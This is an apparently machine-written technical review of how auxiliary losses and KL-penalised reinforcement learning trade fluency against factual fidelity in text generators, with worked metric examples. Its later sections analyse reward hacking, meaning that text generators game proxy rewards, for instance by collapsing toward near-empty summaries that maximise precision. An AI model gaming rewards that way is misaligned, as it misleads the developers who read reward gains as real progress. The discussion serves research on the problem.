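# Balancing fluency and factual fidelity in text generators: auxiliary losses, reinforcement learning and their limits

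## What fluency and fidelity mean when a model writes from a source

Natural language generation is the field of computer science that studies programs that produce text. Often the program writes from a source, such as an article to summarise, a sentence to translate or a table of facts to turn into prose. The output then needs both fluency and fidelity. Fluency means that it reads as grammatical, coherent language, whatever it says. Fidelity means that the source supports everything in it; papers also call this faithfulness, factual consistency, attribution or grounding. A statement that the source contradicts or does not support is called a hallucination.

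Early systems filled in hand-written templates, which made their text reliable but stiff. Neural networks made the text fluent but less reliable. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, cite studies from 2017 to 2021 in which about 30% of the summaries from the best models of the day contained fidelity errors. Researchers have tried to reduce these errors during training, mainly by adding a term to the training loss that penalises unsupported text (an auxiliary loss) or by scoring finished outputs and using reinforcement learning to raise the score (the reward). Both methods usually start from a model that ordinary training has already made fluent, and much of the hallucination comes from that training.

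A small example makes this easier to follow. It is a shortened version of one that Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, took from a set of Wikipedia biographies. The source is a table:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Michael Dahlquist |
| Born | Seattle, Washington |
| Occupation | Drummer |

The dataset pairs this source table with a human-written text, called the reference, which reads "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the table doesn't mention a band.

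### How the model learns to write

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built one of the first encoder-decoder models. One network, the encoder, reads the source and turns it into a list of numbers. A second network, the decoder, uses those numbers to write the output one word at a time, with each word fed back in to help predict the next. Later versions added attention, a mechanism that gives the decoder access to every part of the source. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole output y given a source x is the product of the probabilities assigned to the words in y.

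Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model to make the references probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum over next words, which is the loss for one source and its reference:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

θ is the model's parameters and T is the number of words in the reference. The drummer's reference has ten words, so the loss has ten terms. The term for "drummer" can become small, because the model can predict the word from the table. The term for "Silkworm" stays large. At a probability of 1 in 1,000 it adds 6.9 to the loss, and at 1 in 10 it would add 2.3. No part of the formula measures whether the table supports the word.

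Most current language models instead use a decoder-only architecture, in which a single network handles source and output together. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who describe this shift in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, fine-tune both kinds of model on tasks with the same loss, the log-likelihood of the target text. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) treats the decoder-only model as an encoder-decoder whose two halves share parameters. The discussion of the loss below therefore applies to both architectures.

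### Why the references teach hallucination

The biographies come from WikiBio, a dataset of 728,321 infoboxes (the summary tables on Wikipedia pages), each matched automatically with the first sentence of its article, which wasn't written to describe the infobox. When Dhingra and colleagues asked three people per example whether the table supported everything in the reference sentence, the majority said yes for only 38%. The figure is rough because agreement between the judges was only fair (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a separate comparison, the researchers told crowd workers to count unsupported additions against a sentence, and the workers rated the best model's sentences above the references.

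News summaries are less faithful to their sources. XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, uses the journalist's introductory sentence as the summary, and that sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three trained annotators check summaries of 500 articles. All three marked at least one word as hallucinated in 76.9% of the references. For the four models tested, all trained on such references, the figure ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%.

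Those similar percentages don't prove that the models were imitating, but the loss gives them every reason to. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, start from the fact that minimising it amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the references:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log p_\theta] + \text{constant}$$

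A model that gives zero probability to a single reference incurs an infinite loss, so it has to keep some probability on every kind of reference, including bad ones. Of 300 headlines classified from Gigaword, a news corpus in which the model must write the headline from the article's opening, 35% needed a fact that the opening didn't contain. One added "Thursday" to a story about Microsoft software whose opening named no day. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the supported ones. On those figures, about 47% of the loss that training minimizes comes from headlines that a writer faithful to the source could not have produced.

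The model can still reduce that part of the loss. It can't infer "Silkworm" from the table, but it can learn that sentences about drummers tend to continue with "in the", a place and a band. Once it starts that phrase, it will produce a plausible band name. Incomplete references cause the opposite error, omission. Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020) point out in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that references which skip parts of the table teach models to skip them too.

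Another suspected cause is exposure bias, which Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, define as a mismatch between training and use. The decoder is trained only to continue the correct words of the reference, but in use it has to continue its own words, which may be wrong. If it has written "in the California band", the most probable next words name a Californian band, even if the table mentions Seattle. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for the effect in German–English models trained on medical text. On other kinds of text, 33–35% of the translations were hallucinations, against 1–2% on medical text. Further training on whole translations sampled from the model itself lowered the 33–35% to 26–29%, but this training also optimised a word-overlap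 score, so less exposure bias may not explain the whole reduction. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that errors do accumulate and that perplexity, the usual measure of next-word prediction, fails to show it. The size of the problem is still in dispute. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors in large language models need not compound with length, because the model can attend back over everything it has written, while *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports exposure bias in a current 4-billion-parameter model that learned from larger models' reasoning.

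### Contradiction, addition and truth

"Michael Dahlquist was born in Chicago" contradicts the table. "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" adds something that the table neither supports nor rules out. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one. Maynez and colleagues had earlier used a slightly different definition, in which an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, even if the source doesn't contradict the result, so their intrinsic figures aren't quite contradiction rates. They found intrinsic hallucinations in 7.4% of the XSum references and extrinsic ones in 73.1%. The models' extrinsic rates were slightly lower (63.3% to 71.5%), but their intrinsic rates were 16.9% to 19.9%, more than double the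 references' rate. Imitation of bad references can therefore explain the models' extrinsic hallucinations much better than their intrinsic ones.

The reference's "Silkworm" is also an unsupported addition, although it is true. Fidelity is a relation between the text and its source, which is different from truth about the world, or what many papers call factuality. Dahlquist's full infobox gives his musical genre as "Male", so a sentence repeating that would be faithful but false.

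Whether a true addition counts as an error depends on how the text will be used. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are correct and improve the summary, and say that the field has no consensus on this. Accepting them made little difference in their data, because over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were false. Li and colleagues cite later work by Cao and colleagues in which more than half of the hallucinated entities, such as names, were factual. The two results are measures of different things, but in both cases a reader who has only the source can't tell which additions are true.

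### The measures, on one example

The scores below are for four possible outputs from the drummer's table, ignoring case and punctuation. The last output is just the table read out in order.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | PARENT, single words | Copy rate | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
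| Michael Dahlquist was a drummer | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Michael Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle Washington | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Name Michael Dahlquist born Seattle Washington occupation drummer | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

**BLEU** compares the output only with the reference. It calculates the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and applies a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. For the Grateful Dead sentence, the shares are 8/11, 6/10, 5/9 and 4/8, which gives 0.59 with no penalty. The Seattle sentence has a mean of 0.54, which its penalty of e^(1 − 10/8) = 0.78 lowers to 0.42.

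**ROUGE** measures how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. The Grateful Dead sentence contains 6 of the reference's 9 pairs, so it scores 0.67. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order. Researchers often treat ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as signs of informativeness and ROUGE-L as a sign of fluency. The one false sentence in the table scores highest on both BLEU and ROUGE-2.

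**PARENT**, which Dhingra and colleagues designed for this situation, also uses the source. Its precision gives a run of words in the output full credit if the reference contains it, and otherwise credits the share of its words that occur in the table. Its first recall measures how much of the reference's table-supported wording the output reproduces, so "Silkworm" is not counted. Its second measures how much of the table the output covers. PARENT takes a geometric average of the two recalls and combines the result with precision in an F-score, 2PR/(P + R). On single words, with the two recalls weighted equally, the Seattle sentence has a precision of 7/8 and recalls of 4/4 and 3/3, which gives 0.93. The Grateful Dead sentence has a precision of 8/11 and recalls of 3/4 and 2/3, which gives 0.72.

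The full PARENT metric repeats the calculation for runs of up to four words. The bare list in the last row gets a perfect score on single words but shares no three-word run with the reference, so its full score is below 0.1.

Dhingra and colleagues tested these measures against human preferences. Across 13 settings of one model, the correlation with the human ranking was −0.59 for ROUGE, 0.41 for BLEU and 0.76 for PARENT. Tuning the model by ROUGE would therefore have tended to favour worse settings. For single pairs of sentences, PARENT scores matched human preferences only about 60% of the time, so PARENT is much better for comparing systems than for comparing individual outputs.

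**The entailment score** is the probability that an entailment classifier assigns to one text following from another. The classifier divides its probability between "follows", "neutral" and "contradicts". If it gave the Grateful Dead sentence 0.05 for "follows", 0.90 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "contradicts", the score would be 0.05. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between this score and human judgments of fidelity, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1.

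**Copy rate and density** describe how the output uses the source, but neither measures quality. The copy rate is the share of output words that belong to a run shared with the source. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) call it extractive fragment coverage in *Newsroom*. Density adds up the squared lengths of these runs and divides by the length of the output, so long copied passages count for more. The Seattle sentence shares runs of 2, 1 and 2 words with the table, so its copy rate is (2 + 1 + 2)/8 = 0.63 and its density is (4 + 1 + 4)/8 = 1.13.

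### Why no single number will do

Copying is the easiest way for a model to stay faithful to its source. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as summaries overlap less with their sources. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found the same general pattern in human ratings of 10,200 summaries, though the rate varied with the training data. A method can therefore raise a fidelity score just by making the model copy more. Maynez and colleagues warn that the entailment score is especially easy to raise this way, because an article always entails its own first sentence.

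They also used the score to choose among the summaries from their four models. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9%, for the best single model, to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Some of that drop was inevitable because three of the four models already had much lower ROUGE.

Fidelity does not guarantee that a text is worth reading, either. "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer" is fluent and fully supported, and a good entailment classifier should score it near 1, but it leaves out where Dahlquist came from. Detecting that omission requires a measure of content coverage, which is how much of the information that belongs in the output actually appears there.

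Combining scores into one number requires choosing weights, and that choice can change which sentence ranks higher. In a weighted average of BLEU and single-word PARENT from the table above, equal weights give the Seattle sentence 0.68 and the false Grateful Dead sentence 0.65. When BLEU's weight is above about 0.56, the false sentence scores higher.

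## Theory: what a weighted objective can and cannot achieve

Weights matter more in training than in evaluation, because training keeps changing the model for as long as the weighted number improves. With auxiliary losses, that number is a sum:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda_1 L_1(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_k L_k(\theta)$$

A weighted objective adds extra terms to the maximum-likelihood loss L, each multiplied by a weight λ. These terms measure other faults, such as the probability the model gives to unsupported words. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that developers usually have to set such weights by hand before training, and that the results depend heavily on them.

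Reinforcement learning instead scores whole outputs that the model has written, and usually maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

π_θ is the policy, which is the text generator under training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started as. The reward r might be an entailment score. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its size. In this arrangement the reward supplies the pressure towards fidelity and π₀ supplies the fluency. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), developers use the same objective whether the reward comes from human preferences or from automatic checks of correctness. Some recent language models leave out the penalty, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

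The KL penalty here runs in the opposite direction from the KL divergence in maximum-likelihood training, where the loss is infinite if the model gives a reference text zero probability. The penalty averages over the model's own outputs, so the model can stop producing a whole kind of text for a finite penalty. This is useful for removing hallucinated text, but it is harmful when the model also stops producing details that were not hallucinated.

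### Pareto frontiers

An option is Pareto optimal if no available alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on another. The scores of all such options form the Pareto frontier. When the four outputs for the drummer's table are scored by BLEU and single-word PARENT, three are Pareto optimal: the Seattle sentence, the false Grateful Dead sentence and the bare list. The fourth, "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer", is not, because the Seattle sentence beats it on both measures.

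A weighted sum with positive weights always selects a Pareto-optimal option, because any alternative that was better on one measure and no worse on the rest would have a higher sum. This guarantee is weak because different weights can select different options. In the drummer example, the sum selects the bare list when the BLEU weight is below about 0.14 and the false sentence when it is above 0.56. The mathematics doesn't determine the right weight, which depends on how much an error harms the reader compared with an omission or a clumsy sentence.

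Some Pareto-optimal options are out of reach for any weights. Suppose that three summaries have these scores for content coverage and factual precision:

| Summary | Content coverage | Factual precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.9 |

All three are Pareto optimal. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced summary scores 0.5 whatever the weights are, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.55. As *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains, choosing weights amounts to sliding a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two measures) across the plot of scores until it touches the frontier. The line can't touch a point that sits in a dent in the frontier, so no choice of weights will select that point.

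It is less clear how often text generators have such dents. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that they disappear if the policy can randomise freely, because the achievable average scores then form a convex shape. A model that writes the detailed summary half the time and the cautious one the other half averages 0.55 on both measures, which beats the balanced summary. But each reader still gets one of the two lopsided summaries, which the averages hide. The weights also give poor control here, because every mixture of the two summaries scores the same at equal weights, while at any other weights one of the two alone scores highest.

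A real network can't represent every possible policy, so the dents may come back. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies linear networks that learn several prediction tasks through a shared layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do as well as possible on all of them at once. In a narrower layer the tasks compete, and a solution that balances them can lie in a dent that no choice of loss weights reaches. The proofs cover linear networks with squared error, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. The paper also cites experiments in which carefully tuned weighted sums matched or beat more specialised methods.

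Qiu and colleagues instead favour Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each measure. With equal weights, it selects the balanced summary from the table, whose largest shortfall is 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the others. Lu and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly, and one of their methods gave larger rewards whenever the model pushed the frontier outwards. With weights that emphasised accuracy, average accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and answers became shorter and clearer, but with equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. The gains were small, and none of the three rewards measured fidelity to a source.

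### How the policy gradient works

Reinforcement learning has to find out how a change in the model's parameters would change the expected reward. For one source, leaving out the KL penalty for now, the expected reward is a sum over every possible output:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the gradient is the sum of r(y)∇π(y). Nobody can calculate that sum, because there are far too many possible texts. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π∇log π, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the model's own outputs:

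$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, estimates an average from samples. The model writes some outputs, and the program scores each one and changes the parameters to make it more probable in proportion to its reward. The update has the same form as a maximum-likelihood update, except that the model's own text replaces the reference text and the reward multiplies the step. The reward can come from any program or person because it doesn't have to be differentiable, whereas an auxiliary loss normally does.

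Training on a single score for a whole text doesn't identify which words are wrong. The text's log-probability is a sum over its words, so the score raises or lowers the probability of all of them together. If a summary is penalized for one unsupported name, its supported words also become less likely.

Programs usually replace r(y) with r(y) − b, where b is a baseline such as the average reward, to make the gradient estimates less noisy. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the average of ∇log π is therefore zero.

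Consider three candidate summaries of one article:

| Summary | Starting probability | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: detailed, with one unsupported claim | 0.6 | 0 |
| B: detailed and supported | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C: nearly empty | 0.1 | 1 |

The average reward at the start is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.34. Relative to that baseline, A scores −0.34, B +0.46 and C +0.66. C gets the largest push each time the model writes it, but the model writes B three times as often. Weighted by probability, the expected pushes are −0.20 for A, +0.14 for B and +0.07 for C, so training favours B at first. Once the average reward passes 0.8, B is below average and starts to lose probability to C.

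With no KL penalty, the optimum is to write C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because any probability on a second-best text lowers the average reward. They concede that in summarisation a user may want only the best text, but argue that a full distribution is still useful, for example in measuring the model's uncertainty.

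### The optimum with a KL penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. The problem is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

with probabilities that sum to 1. A Lagrange multiplier μ enforces that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

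$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

The terms β and μ are the same for every text, so log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. A text that the starting model never produces still has probability zero afterwards, whatever its reward. The method can therefore make faithful summaries more common only if the model already writes some.

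For the three summaries at β = 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.23 and 2.72. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.60, 0.67 and 0.27, and dividing each product by their sum gives the second row below.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence from start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
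| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1.38 |

Lowering β to 0.25 almost eliminates the unsupported claim. Lowering it further mostly replaces the good summary (B) with the nearly empty one (C). The flaw in the reward is small: C scores 0.2 more than B, although most readers would prefer B. But the optimum multiplies the odds of C against B by e^(0.2/β), which is 1.2 at β = 1, 2.2 at β = 0.25 and 7.4 at β = 0.1. The average reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

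B's share peaks at 56%, when β is about 0.31. To raise it further, the developer has to change the reward or the starting model.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove more generally that varying β traces the Pareto frontier between reward and KL divergence. The last two columns of the table are four points on that frontier. When the reward is imperfect, the damage depends on the exponential of its error divided by β. They also show that averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors but not the ones they share, so averaging entailment classifiers won't help if they all give near-empty summaries the maximum score.

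Actual training falls short of these optima. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) on Reddit post summarization and safety. All three achieved substantially less reward than the frontier at the same KL divergence. Best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the frontier, but it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the high-divergence end.

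The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the logarithm of the entailment probability as the reward, weighted by 1 − α, and weights the KL term by α. This is equivalent to β = α/(1 − α), and the optimal policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by its entailment probability raised to the power 1/β. The paper's two settings, α = 0.2 and α = 0.1, give powers of 4 and 9. Relative to a summary that the classifier rates at 1, a summary rated at 0.5 keeps about 6% of its weight when α = 0.2 and about 0.2% when α = 0.1.

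### Why a reward for precision favours short texts

C's high reward in the example follows from the definition of factual precision, which is the share of an output's claims that the source supports. Suppose a model can make three claims, with chances of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 of being supported. Its expected precision is 0.91 if it makes all three and 0.99 if it makes only the first. Dropping the least certain claim raises expected precision unless all the claims are equally certain.

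An entailment score for the whole text is stricter, because one unsupported claim makes the whole text unsupported. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a one-claim summary is fully supported 95% of the time, a five-claim summary 77% of the time and a ten-claim summary 60% of the time. An extra claim cannot raise this probability, so short texts maximise the reward. Texts copied from the source also maximise it. Roit and colleagues give both risks as their reason for keeping the policy close to the starting model.

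The KL penalty discourages near-empty summaries only to the extent that the starting model rarely writes them. A second reward, for content coverage, discourages them more directly. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines the two forms of weighting by putting the weighted sum of rewards inside the exponential. If A, B and C have coverage scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, equal weights give them total rewards of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.55. At β = 0.1, B's probability is then 93%, compared with 29% before. The weight still matters, since C has the highest total reward if coverage counts for less than 20%, and A does if it counts for more than about 89%. Later experiments on language models use rewards of this kind for detail and relevance.

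### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Even two rewards together are only a proxy for what readers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when increasing a proxy could never reduce the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

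where J₁ and J₂ are the expected values of the two rewards. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Two kinds of pair are unhackable for uninteresting reasons: those in which one reward has the same expected value for every policy, and those in which both rewards rank all the policies identically.

Their main theorem is that no other unhackable pairs exist if the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy that stays in the set when its probabilities change slightly in any direction. The theorem still applies if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets contain open sets too.

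Expected reward is linear in the probabilities a policy assigns to its outputs. With three possible summaries, every policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". For each reward, policies with equal expected reward lie on parallel straight lines. If the lines for the two rewards run at different angles, a small step from any interior point can raise one reward and lower the other.

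This makes the condition much stricter than ranking individual texts correctly. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.3, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 0.6. Both rank B first, C second and A last. But switching from a model that writes A and B half the time each to one that always writes C raises the average proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.3. If the only available policies were always writing A, always writing B and always writing C, this proxy would be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs an extra condition, which excludes policies that all lie on a single line.

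The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A text generator with a length limit fits this if the state is the source plus the words so far and the action is the next word. The open-set assumption is harder to meet. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a text of 20 words can have more than 10^89 different beginnings, and the next-word probabilities would have to be separately adjustable after each one. A network with billions of parameters can't do that, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A proxy can still be hackable for such a network, since that takes only one pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

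Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises it for accepting only proxies that match the true reward up to scaling. The definition counts any reversal between two policies, even if the reversal is small and training is unlikely to move from one policy to the other. A hackable proxy can therefore still be useful. Since nearly all proxies are hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation, and a KL penalty is one way to limit it. In the three-summary example, though, finding the best β required knowing that B was the good summary, which cannot be inferred from the reward alone. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) treat the safety of a particular proxy as an empirical question, and they observed text generators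 gaming learned rewards.

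## Experiments that add fidelity terms to the training loss

An auxiliary loss is also a proxy for fidelity, so its safety has to be tested by experiment. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers tested loss terms that compare the generated text with its source, give the network a second task, train it on incorrect sentences, or ignore suspect training data. Their models were small by today's standards, but most of the experiments trained the same model with and without the new term, so they give fairly direct evidence of its effects, good and bad.

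### Matching the text to the table

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, trained a Transformer, the attention-based kind of network that current language models use, to write biographies from tables. Their dataset, Wikiperson, has about 310,000 tables, and its references run to several sentences. They added two measures of mismatch to the maximum-likelihood loss:

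$$L = L_{\text{mle}} + \lambda L_{\text{disagree}} + \gamma L_{\text{OT}}$$

The embedding loss, L_disagree, is the squared distance between two averages:

$$L_{\text{disagree}} = \lVert \hat{V}_{\text{table}} - \hat{V}_{\text{text}} \rVert^2$$

V̂_table is the average of the vectors that the network computes for the table, and V̂_text is the average for the reference. The model's own output doesn't appear in the formula, so any effect on fidelity is indirect. With the drummer's table, training would pull the encoding of the table towards that of a sentence containing "Silkworm".

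The optimal-transport loss, L_OT, does use the model's own output. A program extracts the nouns from the table and from the generated text. It divides one unit of weight equally among the table's nouns and another among the text's nouns, and then looks for the cheapest way to move the first set of weights onto the second:

$$L_{\text{OT}} = \min_{U} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} U_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j), \qquad d(x, y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

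U_ij is the weight moved from table noun i to text noun j, and d is the cosine distance between their word vectors, which is 0 for identical words. Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used an iterative approximation.

Suppose that a table contains only the nouns "Dahlquist", "drummer" and "Seattle", that "Seattle" is 0.4 from "California", and that all other pairs of different words are 0.9 apart. A text with the same three nouns has a loss of zero. If it has "California" in place of "Seattle", a third of the weight moves a distance of 0.4, so the loss is 0.13. If it leaves the place out, a third of the weight moves a distance of 0.9, so the loss is 0.30. With these distances, the loss penalizes omitting the city more than twice as heavily as getting it wrong. Unlike a reward for precision, the loss discourages omission, but it penalizes plausible substitutes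 only lightly because related words tend to have similar vectors.

One technical obstacle is that choosing a word is not differentiable, because a tiny change in the parameters either leaves the chosen word unchanged or replaces it with another. Soft-argmax avoids this by replacing the chosen word's vector with an average of all the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.9 and "Chicago" 0.1, the average lies a tenth of the way from "Seattle" to "Chicago". The average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the loss has a gradient.

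Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each component with BLEU, PARENT and PARENT-T, their own version of PARENT that compares the output only with the table:

| Model | BLEU | PARENT | PARENT-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 24.49 | 48.31 | 49.89 |
| With copy mechanism | 24.57 | 51.87 | 54.29 |
| With copy mechanism and fewer parameters | 25.07 | 51.76 | 54.36 |
| The same, plus embedding loss | 23.86 | 52.72 | 55.30 |
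| The same, plus transport loss | 25.29 | 52.74 | 55.80 |
| The same, plus both losses | 24.56 | 53.06 | 56.10 |

The copy mechanism, an architectural change that lets the decoder take words directly from the table, raised PARENT-T by 4.4 points, while the two losses together raised it by 1.7. The transport loss alone produced most of that 1.7-point gain and also raised BLEU slightly. Adding the embedding loss raised PARENT-T by another 0.3 points but lowered BLEU by 0.7.

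PARENT-T also scores models trained with these losses generously, because a loss that matches the nouns in the two texts optimizes much the same thing that PARENT-T measures. PARENT-T's precision is the share of the output's wording that occurs in the table, and its recall is the share of the table that occurs in the output. The bare list of the drummer's details, which scores below 0.1 on full PARENT, would get a perfect PARENT-T score.

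The human ratings don't show whether the two losses improved fidelity. Raters checked 100 outputs from each system and found that 79.8% of the entities in the new model's texts were in the table, compared with 76.6% for the best older system. Fluency was about the same (3.01 and 3.03 out of 4). But the new model is a Transformer and the older systems used recurrent networks, so the gain may have come from the change in architecture. The raters never saw outputs from the Transformer trained without the two losses.

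### Reconstructing the table

Another kind of auxiliary loss gives the network a second task that it can do well only if its internal state contains the right facts. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, tried this on RotoWire, a dataset of about 4,900 basketball reports that average 337 words. Each report comes with about 628 records, such as "Russell Westbrook, points, 50".

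They divided the decoder's hidden states (the vectors it computes as it writes) into blocks. A small extra network then had to make K predictions of records from each block b:

$$L_{\text{rec}}(b) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min_{r \in s}\big[-\log p_k(r \mid b)\big]$$

Here s is the set of records for the game. For each prediction, the minimum selects the record to which the network already assigns the highest probability, and training raises that probability further. A block about one player's rebounds therefore doesn't have to encode all 628 records. But the formula doesn't require the passage to mention the predicted record. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020) addresses this with a network that reconstructs, in order, every field of the records selected for the report.

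Wiseman and colleagues tested their models with a program that extracts facts from a report and checks them against the records. With a basic copy mechanism, 47.6% of the extracted facts were correct. Adding the reconstruction loss raised this to 57.8%, and adding a second term, which made the K predictions more alike, raised it to 60.7%. BLEU fell from 10.4 to 10.0 with the reconstruction loss, then rose to 12.8 with both terms. But with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts instead of committing to one word at a time, adding the second term to the reconstruction loss lowered the share of correct facts from 62.1% to 57.5%.

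A better copy mechanism helped more than either loss term. It first predicts whether to copy and then which record to copy, so it compares records only with each other, not with ordinary words. Without a reconstruction loss, it was right 68.9% of the time and had a BLEU of 13.3. A fill-in-the-blanks template was right 99% of the time but had a BLEU of 6.9.

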